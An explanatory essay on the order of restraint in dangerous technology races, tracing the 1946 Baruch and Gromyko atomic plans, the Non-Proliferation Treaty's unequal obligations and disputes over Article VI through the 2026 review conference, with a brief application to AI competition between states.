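# Which states should restrain first in a race for a dangerous dual-use technology

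## What does it mean for one state to restrain first?

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. When only some states have mastered the dangerous uses, an agreement to limit them must set the order in which states act as well as the goal. The states that have the capability may cut back before the others accept limits, afterwards, or at the same time. Governments first argued about this order at length in 1946, in negotiations over atomic energy, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

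In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission. Its twelve members were to propose ways of removing atomic weapons from national arsenals and protecting states that complied from those that cheated. The work was to proceed in stages, with success at each stage building confidence for the next, but the Assembly did not specify the stages. In June the Commission heard two incompatible proposals, five days apart, for what the stages should be.

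### The two plans of 1946

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the Commission, spoke on 14 June. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic work dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Events would run in roughly this order:

1. States agree on a charter for the Authority, which fixes the stages or the rules for passing from one stage to the next.
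2. The Authority sets itself up, surveys the world's uranium and thorium, brings them under its control and takes over the plants that make fissionable material.
3. Penalties for violations come into force, and no permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to shield a violator.
4. Once the whole system is working, states stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the existing ones, and the Authority receives the full know-how.

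Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention that started with disarmament, the last step in Baruch's plan. Its parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop producing and storing them, and to destroy all stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention's entry into force. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violators. Gromyko restated these terms two years later at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). On inspection, the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports his position that measures to ensure observance should come only after states had implemented the convention. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946), in *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, reported in a cable home that evening that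 Gromyko also wanted a committee to study the policing of production, control and sanctions. The Soviet proposal therefore included control only as a subject for study and set no date for it.

Both governments said their eventual goal was a world without national atomic weapons and with some international check on cheating. They disagreed about the veto and about who should own mines and reactors. Each also believed that the other's proposed order of steps would leave it worse off partway through, and neither belief was unreasonable.

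To the Americans, the Soviet draft meant destroying their bombs in three months with only signatures as assurance. Baruch told the Commission that states had tried simple renunciation before and that it had failed. *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, records the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listing failed prohibitions, including old ones on poisoning wells and on certain explosive projectiles. According to the Department of Energy, the United States was also demobilising its conventional forces quickly, saw Soviet troops as a threat in Europe and would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Early disarmament would therefore have left the United States more vulnerable in Europe even if the Soviet Union had fully complied with the convention.

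For the Soviet Union, the risk lay in the early stages. Zaidi and Dafoe's history of these negotiations, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), points out that the survey of raw materials would have made the Soviet Union reveal secret information while the United States gave up little. The United States could then have abandoned the process partway through with little loss, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Gromyko complained in 1948 that the Americans had a detailed programme for inspecting the sources of raw materials but had never named a date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel. Under the control plan, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the Commission would decide when a stage was complete. The Soviet Union could count on only one ally on the Commission, Poland. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the General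 Assembly in October 1946 that the whole plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly, as David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

Both sides also argued from principle. Gromyko argued that inspectors have nothing to enforce until states have decided to prohibit the weapon. He replied to the worry about cheating by saying that it could be raised against any treaty, and according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, he told a committee of the Commission in July 1946 that no inspection could guarantee peace. Baruch answered, in a December text from the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1946), that outlawing the weapon was an essential part of any system, but that a convention alone could not protect the states that obeyed it.

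Baruch has the stronger argument, though not by as much as he thought. States can write a prohibition into a treaty, so that inspectors know what they are enforcing, and still delay destroying the bombs until inspection works. That answers Gromyko's point about purpose, but not his other complaint, that the state with the bombs and its friends would decide how long the delay lasts.

The Soviet position later changed. Holloway writes for the Wilson Center that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. At the end of December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. The Soviet delegation submitted detailed proposals for control in 1947, and in 1948 it offered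 to bring the ban and the controls into force at the same time, but by then the talks were nearly over. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Holders, followers and kinds of restraint

A holder is a state that already has the dangerous capability. In 1946 the United States was the only holder, and every other state was a non-holder. In a race that is still under way, the leader is the state that is ahead, and a follower is a state trying to catch up. The Soviet Union was both a non-holder and a follower, since Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Mexico, whose delegate spoke in support of Baruch, was a non-holder but not a follower. Promising not to build can be a much larger sacrifice for one non-holder than for another, because a follower gives up a weapon it expects to have within a few years, while a state outside the race gives up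 an option it might never have used.

Restraint here means any limit that a state accepts on a capability. It can take four forms:

- giving the capability up, as both plans of 1946 would eventually have required of the United States;
- capping it, for instance by halting manufacture and keeping the existing stock, which for the United States in 1947 was fewer than twenty bombs;
- pausing its development, which neither government did while it negotiated;
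- not passing it on to others.

The United States was already practising the fourth of these, not passing a capability on, when Baruch spoke. It was withholding its technical secrets and meant to release them only as the treaty took effect. Such withholding is a real limit, and it is the holder's share of nonproliferation, the effort to keep a capability from spreading. But it usually requires little sacrifice and also protects the holder's advantage, so a holder should not expect a follower to be persuaded by secrecy as proof of restraint.

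Asymmetric obligations are duties under one agreement that differ between states in content, amount or timing. For example, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, sets different duties for states with and without nuclear weapons. In Baruch's plan the asymmetry was mostly one of timing. Every state would eventually have been under the same Authority, but the early steps fell hardest on a state with a secret programme and the late ones on the state with the bombs. Gromyko's draft set identical duties and deadlines for every party, but only one party had anything to destroy. Identical duties can therefore create very unequal burdens, and a complaint about unequal treatment may be about the duties or the burdens.

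### Why the order matters

The order matters mainly because two states can seldom act at the same instant and watch each other do it. The state that goes first does its part and then has to wait, with only a promise that the other will follow. During that time the second state can refuse openly, cheat in secret or keep finding reasons for delay. It may also have less reason to keep its promise once it has what it wanted.

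The trust this takes depends on what the first mover could gain and lose. Suppose it gains G if the other side follows through and loses L if the other side betrays it, both measured against having no deal, and let p be the probability that the other side follows through. Going first has a positive expected value only if pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L/(G + L). If the loss would be nine times the gain, the first mover needs to be more than 90 per cent sure of the other side.

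The size of L depends a good deal on whether the first mover can undo its step. Gromyko's draft dealt with weapons and left raw materials and research largely alone, so the United States could have built bombs again, given time, though it would have been exposed while it did so. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had to offer information early on, which it could not take back. Potyarkin and Kortunov (1986), in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament*, an official Soviet collection, object that the American plan would have let the Americans gather military intelligence. The collection is propaganda and blames Washington for nearly everything, but this worry was reasonable, because if the scheme had collapsed after the survey, the Americans would still have known where the Soviet uranium was.

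Verification, or checking that other states are keeping an agreement, shortens the time a violation can go unnoticed. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months, perhaps much less, if it seized one of the Authority's plants. Fast detection was therefore central to his case for putting controls first.

Negotiators can also reduce the first mover's risk through the design of the deal. One method is to divide the exchange into small steps. A state that is cheated then loses only one step, and the other side has to keep complying to gain the rest of the deal. Zaidi and Dafoe trace how American planners tried this. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's scientific research office, proposed a sequence that began with sharing basic science, moved on to inspection, and ended with converting the American bombs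 to peaceful uses. A month later the State Department loosened the sequence so that states could start one stage before finishing the previous one. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, on which Baruch based his plan, added a safeguard that would limit the harm from betrayal without changing who went first. It proposed spreading the Authority's reactors and other plants over several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far behind if the scheme broke down.

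### Four possible orders

States can settle the question of order in four ways:

- Holders first: states with the capability reduce it or give it up before others accept further limits, which is the disarmament-first position.
- Non-holders first: states without the capability forgo it before holders reduce theirs, usually on the controls-first view that inspection and limits on everyone must work before holders give anything up.
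- All together: every state takes on the prohibition and the inspection at the same time, as the Soviet Union proposed in 1948.
- Alternating steps: each side's next step depends on the other side's last one, under a schedule of phased restraint.

Gromyko's 1946 draft belongs with the first of these. Its wording treated all states equally, but the United States, the only state with bombs, would have had to destroy them before anyone had set up inspection. Baruch's plan is harder to place. The United States would have released information and yielded some control of its atomic industry in stages, but it would have kept the bombs, which the Soviet Union wanted it to give up, until the control system was complete. The plan therefore put controls first, with some alternation on smaller items.

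### Fair, prudent and agreeable

People who argue about which state should restrain first often confuse three questions. The first is who ought in fairness to bear the burden, given who created the danger, who benefits from the present position and who would lose least by yielding. The second is which order would be prudent, leaving a state, or the world, safest if the others behave as they probably will. The third is which order all the necessary parties would sign and keep.

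Both sides mixed up fairness and prudence in 1946. Baruch spoke of the heavy obligations that fell on the United States because it possessed the bomb, which is a claim about fairness, but he wanted guarantees before the United States fulfilled them, which is a matter of prudence. Potyarkin and Kortunov reject his plan as both incompatible with Soviet security and inequitable. A negotiator would have to answer those two complaints differently. Better guarantees might have made the plan safer for the Soviet Union but no fairer, and a fairer division of burdens might have left both countries more exposed.

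Whether states can agree on an order is a separate question from whether that order is fair or prudent. Ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the American approach, but that majority meant little without the Soviet Union, whose bomb programme the plan most needed to stop. It isn't clear that any order would have won Soviet agreement. Four decades later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, because expectations diverged widely, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The collapse of the talks is therefore poor evidence against either order.

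The question now arises for artificial intelligence, where the United States leads, China follows closely and most states have no developer of the most capable models. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history partly with AI in mind, and two of the differences they list between AI and nuclear weapons affect which state should restrain first. Countries could detect nuclear tests and missile deployments by their own means, but AI development is harder to check from outside, so a state that went first might stay exposed for longer. A state also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it has enough to strike back after an attack, whereas they see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI levels off in this way. A leader that paused would therefore be giving up an advantage that might still be growing.

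## What did the nuclear bargain ask of each side, and was it kept?

By the end of 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. President Kennedy had feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s (quoted in Firmage 1969). The United States and the Soviet Union, which had failed to agree in 1946, now shared an interest in keeping the number down. Between 1965 and 1968 they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with each other and with states that had no nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968, took effect in March 1970 and now has about 190 parties.

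The order of obligations in the NPT was closer to Baruch's proposal than to Gromyko's. States without nuclear weapons took on their duties immediately, under inspection, while states with them kept their weapons and promised to negotiate about them, without a deadline.

### The treaty article by article

The table summarises the most relevant articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, using the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

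| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Do not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and do not help a non-holder get them | No duty |
| II | No duty | Do not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-holders only under inspection | The same export rule, and inspection of all nuclear material in their own peaceful activities |
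| IV | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and help others to obtain it | The same |
| VI | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The same |
| IX | Are those that tested before 1967 | Are every other party, whatever it has built since |
| X | May withdraw on three months' notice | The same |

Article III sets a timetable for the non-holders. A state that joined at the start had to begin talks on inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear programmes, within 180 days. The resulting agreement had to take effect within eighteen months after talks began. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. All five have since let the IAEA inspect some of their civilian plants, but they chose which ones, and the inspections do not cover their weapons.

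The cut-off date in Article IX permanently closes the group of recognised holders. India, which refused to join the treaty and tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. The parties could in principle change the date, but under Article VIII an amendment needs the votes of all the nuclear-weapon states among them.

Articles IV and X leave a gap in the non-holders' side of the bargain. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so a non-holder can come close to a weapon without breaking the treaty. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* recounts a State Department analyst's 1968 warning that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and arm itself quickly. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, although it had already been violating its inspection duties as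 a member.

Article X also set an initial term of twenty-five years, after which the parties would decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed time. Until that vote, the non-holders could threaten to withhold support for an extension if they thought the holders were not doing their part.

### How the non-holders obtained Article VI

The General Assembly set the terms of the argument on 19 November 1965, when it called for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. A law journal's reprint, *U.N. General Assembly Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), gives the vote as 93 to none, with France, Pakistan, Cuba, Guinea and Romania abstaining.

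Negotiators drafted the treaty in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. Eight of its members belonged to neither alliance, including Mexico, India, Brazil and Sweden. In a memorandum of August 1966, these eight linked a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons to steps by the states that already had them, such as ending all nuclear tests, halting the production of bomb material and reducing stocks. They wanted the treaty to include restraint by the nuclear states, either alongside their own or after it, but did not ask those states to disarm before anyone else signed.

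On 24 August 1967 the superpowers submitted identical but separate treaty drafts, according to a United Nations summary of that year's talks. Both drafts mentioned disarmament in the preamble, which states the parties' aims, but neither had a binding article on it. Mexico proposed one the following month. Its article bound only the nuclear-weapon states and listed what they should negotiate: a ban on all tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the elimination of existing stocks and of the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

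American officials had their own reasons to accept something of this kind. According to documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, they knew that the non-holders feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status", and they wanted the treaty to look more balanced. The next joint draft, in January 1968, therefore contained an Article VI, but a much weaker one than Mexico's. It dropped the list of measures and placed the duty on "each of the Parties", so Ireland had the same obligation to negotiate as the Soviet Union. Sweden then obtained two improvements, an explicit mention of nuclear disarmament and the words "at an early date", although in the final text those words apply to ending the arms race and not to disarmament.

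The bargaining continued in New York that spring. García Robles (1968) told his government in *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* that Washington and Moscow had accepted some of the changes that Latin American states proposed. Argentina and Brazil still withheld their support, because the treaty would stop them from setting off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. In its resolution commending the finished treaty, the United Nations asked the nuclear-weapon states and the Geneva committee to pursue disarmament talks "urgently". Italian leaders remained unhappy, and American intelligence reported that they too complained of second-class status.

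The non-holders made Article VI one of their conditions for signing, and the holders agreed to wording that they expected to require little of them. British officials of the time worried mainly about nuclear sharing within NATO and how inspection would work, and paid rather little attention to the article. Each side could therefore leave the talks with a different idea of what the holders owed.

### A duty to negotiate or a duty to succeed?

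Article VI obliges the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to halt the nuclear arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, meaning the reduction of all armed forces worldwide. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest attempt is enough to meet this obligation.

Christopher Ford, then the US government's special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, argued in *Debating Disarmament* (2007) that the bargain has been kept. The treaty requires states to "pursue" negotiations, and no state can promise the outcome of a negotiation that needs other states' consent. The drafting history also supports him. Delegations had the option of firmer language and did not adopt it, and Mexico's delegate had accepted that the nuclear-armed states could not commit themselves in advance to particular disarmament agreements.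 The preamble supports him too, since it refers to easing tension and strengthening trust in order to make disarmament possible. *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, calls the obligation vague and notes that it has no clear timeline.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, took the broader view in July 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges also declared unanimously that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament". They reasoned that Article VI requires states to achieve disarmament as well as to negotiate in good faith, but they set no deadline. Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, defends this broader reading in *Interpreting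 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011) and argues that governments have wrongly treated disarmament as a lesser part of the treaty than nonproliferation. Ford replies that the Court's opinion was advisory, and so binds no state, and that nobody had asked the Court about Article VI.

The narrow reading fits the words and the history better, but it requires more of the holders than they sometimes admit. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the same court held that states with a duty to negotiate must do so meaningfully, and that a state fails to do so if it insists on its own position without considering any change. A holder that refused all talks for years would therefore breach Article VI even if the duty is only to negotiate. The narrow reading does rule out the simpler argument that the holders must have broken their promise because the weapons still exist.

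In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not agree to appear. On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering Article VI. It found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because its earlier statements had not made the three governments aware that it was accusing them of a breach. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, which the president decided with his casting vote, and nine to seven in the other two. No court has yet ruled on whether a particular nuclear-armed state has met its duty to negotiate.

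### What each side has done since 1970

The states that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their side of the bargain. Of these roughly 185 states, only North Korea has left the treaty and built nuclear weapons. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while members, and the IAEA has found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but never joined, so they broke no promise. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the NPT and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. The treaty probably deserves part of that credit, though some of those states had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally and others may never have wanted a bomb.

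The holders have also complied with Article I fairly well, with one standing complaint. The United States keeps nuclear weapons on some allies' territory, which several states criticised at the treaty's most recent review conference. According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the European governments concerned replied that the practice is compatible with the letter of the treaty.

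Judgments of how well the holders kept their promise on disarmament depend a good deal on the starting year. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970. The Federation of American Scientists puts the peak at about 70,300, in 1986, so the total nearly doubled in the first sixteen years after the holders promised to negotiate an early end to the arms race. Non-holders complained at the early review conferences that governments were enforcing only half of the treaty. According to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, the superpowers replied by citing their first two agreements limiting strategic weapons. Those agreements did not stop the number of warheads from rising.

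The total then fell steeply. By January 2025 the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is about 83 per cent below the peak and about a third of the 1970 figure. The end of the Cold War and a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow account for most of the decline, and it is hard to say what Article VI contributed.

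The decline has since slowed greatly. Wan (2026), who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, writes in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that reductions have stagnated over the past decade, that all the nuclear-weapon states are modernising their arsenals and that some are enlarging them. The total number of warheads is still falling slowly as the United States and Russia dismantle retired warheads, which does not reduce the number their forces could use.

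The holders also made more specific promises, the most important of them in 1995, when the treaty's trial period ended. Britain told that year's conference that it was fully committed to practical disarmament measures, according to the Acronym Institute, a British research group. On 11 May the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted a set of principles that called for a complete test ban by 1996, early negotiations to ban the production of bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear-weapon states to reduce their arsenals. A separate resolution called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

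The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was permanent and legally binding, but the promises that accompanied it were only political. The non-holders therefore gave up their chance to let the treaty lapse in exchange for promises they could not enforce. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, because several states whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Negotiations to ban the production of bomb material have not begun, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone.

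In 2000 the parties agreed by consensus on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals entirely, and the parties agreed that cuts should be irreversible. Several of the other steps were concrete enough to check:

- Bring the test ban into force early, and stop testing until then. The ban is not in force, but none of the five has openly carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1996. The United States accuses China of a secret one in 2020.
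- Conclude a treaty on bomb material within five years. Talks never started.
- Bring START II, a US-Russian treaty on strategic weapons, into force, agree on a START III, and preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States left the 1972 treaty in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II the next day, and the two never concluded START III.
- Report regularly on progress. The five have produced reports, but at review conferences non-holders still press for more detail and a chance to question them.

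A 64-point action plan followed in 2010. Gaillot judges in *Is the NPT too big to fail?* that the parties have largely failed to carry out these plans, particularly on disarmament. That seems right about the specific promises, but the United States and Russia did dismantle thousands of warheads in the same years.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended the exchange of data, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Moscow had offered to observe the limits for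 one more year if Washington did the same. Washington did not accept and described the expiry date as "the end of an era", according to *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), from the British security think tank BASIC. American officials argued that a treaty between two countries no longer matched the strategic situation.

That argument is about China, which has around 600 warheads and is building more. At the 2026 review conference, the American delegate said that all five nuclear-weapon states have duties under Article VI and invited them to joint talks. China's delegate answered that Washington was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, and that China had no interest in such talks. The nuclear-weapon states therefore also disagree among themselves about who should restrain first. China wants the two largest arsenals to shrink before it accepts limits, and the United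 States does not want to accept new limits while China is free to expand its arsenal. Each can say it is willing to negotiate on its own terms, so it is hard to prove that either has breached its duty of good faith. The five have signed no new treaty to cut their arsenals since 2010.

### The failed review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only by consensus. The conferences of 1980, 1990, 2005 and 2015 ended without an agreed text. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an observer's account of the final day of the 2026 conference, that three conferences in a row had never failed before.

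At the 2015 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which the parties had called for in 1995. At the 2022 review conference, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its forces had occupied. Neither review conference broke down directly over the pace of disarmament, although the 2015 dispute involved an unkept promise.

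The third conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026, during a fragile ceasefire between the United States and Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, and a second war had begun in February 2026. The United States wanted the final document to fault Iran for violating its inspection duties, while Iran wanted it to condemn attacks by two nuclear-armed states on facilities under international inspection.

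By the last day, only one paragraph of the draft was still in dispute and shown in brackets. It expressed serious concern about unresolved breaches of inspection duties without saying whose they were, and ended by saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Anonymous diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping a passage faulting Iran and that Iran refused to accept it. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the conference, so no state had to block it in public. The American delegate said afterwards that his government had been ready to accept the draft. He proposed saving the part on improving future reviews as a separate decision, but Russia and China objected.

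The quarrel over disarmament took place earlier, while delegates were revising the draft. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their disagreements with one another, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The first draft had thirteen pages and the last had eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what had gone or become weaker by the end, including:

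- the urgency of nuclear disarmament, and criticism of states that modernise or expand their arsenals
- a successor to New START
- pledges not to use nuclear weapons first
- a halt to the production of bomb material
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the holders to keep their weapons indefinitely.

That last principle goes back to the exchange of 1995. Earlier drafts would also have asked the five nuclear-weapon states to present reports on their own conduct in open, interactive sessions in every review cycle. According to Elbahtimy, the final draft asked them to do so only in the next cycle, in a "private plenary". The United States also tried to delete language supporting the test ban, but the non-holders succeeded in keeping it. Ireland, speaking for a group of six non-holders that includes Brazil, Egypt and Mexico, said afterwards that it had expected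 more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states.

Observers disagree about which of these disputes mattered more. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House also calls the Iran conflict the primary cause, but adds that something else might have made the conference fail if Iran had not. Wan thinks the Iran explanation hides the weakness of an already modest draft. BASIC considers the imbalance between the restraint that holders demand of others and the restraint they practise more damaging than any single crisis.

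These accounts partly explain different things. The Iran paragraph is the best explanation of why the conference adopted nothing. It was the only text still in brackets, and Washington said it would have accepted the rest. No non-holder is on record as threatening to block the final draft because it was too weak on disarmament. The conduct of the five explains why the draft contained so little and why, by Elbahtimy's account, many of the treaty's traditional supporters had become indifferent to whether it passed. If the United States and Iran had agreed on a sentence, the conference might well have adopted a document that committed the holders to almost nothing new.

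## Why do states outside the nuclear club call the bargain unequal?

States without nuclear weapons have objected to the NPT since before it opened for signature, but for different reasons. Some object that the treaty allows five states to have weapons it denies to everyone else. Others accept that arrangement as temporary but object that it has lasted too long. States also complain about lenient treatment of favoured states, limits on civilian nuclear technology, and who writes the rules. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others.

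### Unequal rights fixed by a date

India objected on principle from the start. In 1965 it called for a non-discriminatory treaty, and in 1968 it declined to sign the NPT, which the superpowers had drafted. China, which had attacked India across the Himalayas in 1962, tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the treaty's cut-off date. The treaty therefore recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state and would have barred India from becoming one.

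India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests that autumn in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five recognised holders safer. He thought the inequality went well beyond those five, because NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia were all protected by somebody's nuclear weapons, while Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. Singh called these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He proposed either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone.

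The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, makes a related complaint about NATO. It thinks that allies which host American nuclear bombs and would deliver them in wartime form a third class of treaty party (Carnegie 2012).

Christopher Ford, the former American official who defends the narrow reading of Article VI, gives the bluntest reply in an essay for the Hudson Institute. He writes that states have always tried to keep useful weapons from their rivals, and the rivals rarely called it unfair. Ford thinks fairness matters less with nuclear weapons because, unlike earlier weapons, they could end civilisation. He calls an unequal distribution that prevents a catastrophe "a perfectly good solution", and argues that the world would be fairer but more dangerous if more states had nuclear weapons. He also thinks critics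 are inconsistent if they call these weapons useless and then call it unjust to be without them.

Ford's argument is strong against Singh's second remedy, since any state with a nuclear-armed rival could claim equal security. Pakistan tested its own weapons on 28 and 30 May, within three weeks of India's tests, although Singh argued that it had been able to build them for years. Ford's argument is much weaker against Singh's first remedy. If survival is the standard, the existing arsenals also need justifying, and Ford concedes that whether anyone should have the weapons is a real moral question.

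Most non-holders also have a selfish reason to accept the inequality. A state that gives up the bomb gets its neighbours' promise, under inspection, to do the same, and a neighbour's bomb may worry it more than a distant great power's. Graham and Shaw (1998) report that the belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security helped to make the treaty permanent in 1995. Graham had led the American effort at that year's conference. This argument is weakest for India, because China, the neighbour it feared most, was one of the five states with no duty to abstain. But an Indian critic in Himal Southasian doubted that this fear was the motive for India's 1998 tests, arguing that India was more secure then than ten years earlier, partly because relations with China had improved. The critic also argued that talk of nuclear apartheid did not explain the tests.

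### A promise not kept

Most states without nuclear weapons joined the NPT, and their main complaint is about what happened afterwards. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that states will tolerate unequal rules if there is a principled reason for them, and that the reason in the NPT was that the inequality would end. Non-holders now believe that a treaty meant to lead to disarmament has become a way of managing the present world in the holders' interests.

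The Non-Aligned Movement has called the bargain unequal for decades, and so has the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states for which Ireland spoke at the 2026 NPT conference. Tannenwald quotes Hisham Badr, an Egyptian ambassador, who said that his region felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". According to the South African government, its ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, told the 2026 conference that modernising arsenals contradicts the commitment to negotiate in good faith.

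The nuclear-weapon states did particular damage to trust in the bargain at the 2005 review conference. Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, recount how the Bush administration, with Russian and French support, refused to honour earlier disarmament agreements, arguing that another government had made them in other circumstances. Step-by-step disarmament depends on each step surviving a change of government, so the refusal gave states without nuclear weapons good reason to trust later promises less.

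Defenders of the bargain answer that the non-holders freely signed a treaty with no deadline for disarmament, and in 1995 let it become permanent. The United States and Russia have also dismantled most of their Cold War arsenals. Tannenwald quotes a senior American official who said that slow progress on disarmament would disappoint many states, but an Iranian arsenal would be an "existential threat" to the whole regime.

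When a member objects to having two classes of state, the nuclear-weapon states can fairly answer that it freely agreed to them. That answer is weaker when the member wants them to carry out their side of the agreement, including the promises of 1995. The nuclear-weapon states also say that the world must become safer before they can disarm. Müller and Wunderlich accept that tension slows disarmament, but they point out that the nuclear-weapon states have done the most to create it.

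### Uneven enforcement

Egypt gave up the option of nuclear weapons and then spent years persuading other Arab and non-aligned states to support the NPT. Israel never joined. It neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, as The Times of Israel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of weapons* notes, though most governments assume it has them. In 1995 Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Kuwait and Lebanon refused to accept a permanent treaty unless Israel joined, but settled for the resolution on a Middle East zone. In 2010 the parties agreed to hold a conference on that zone in 2012, but it did not take place. The Arab League blamed the United States for failing to bring Israel, while American officials blamed Arab governments for refusing to talk to Israel directly. Egypt's delegation walked out of an NPT meeting the following spring.

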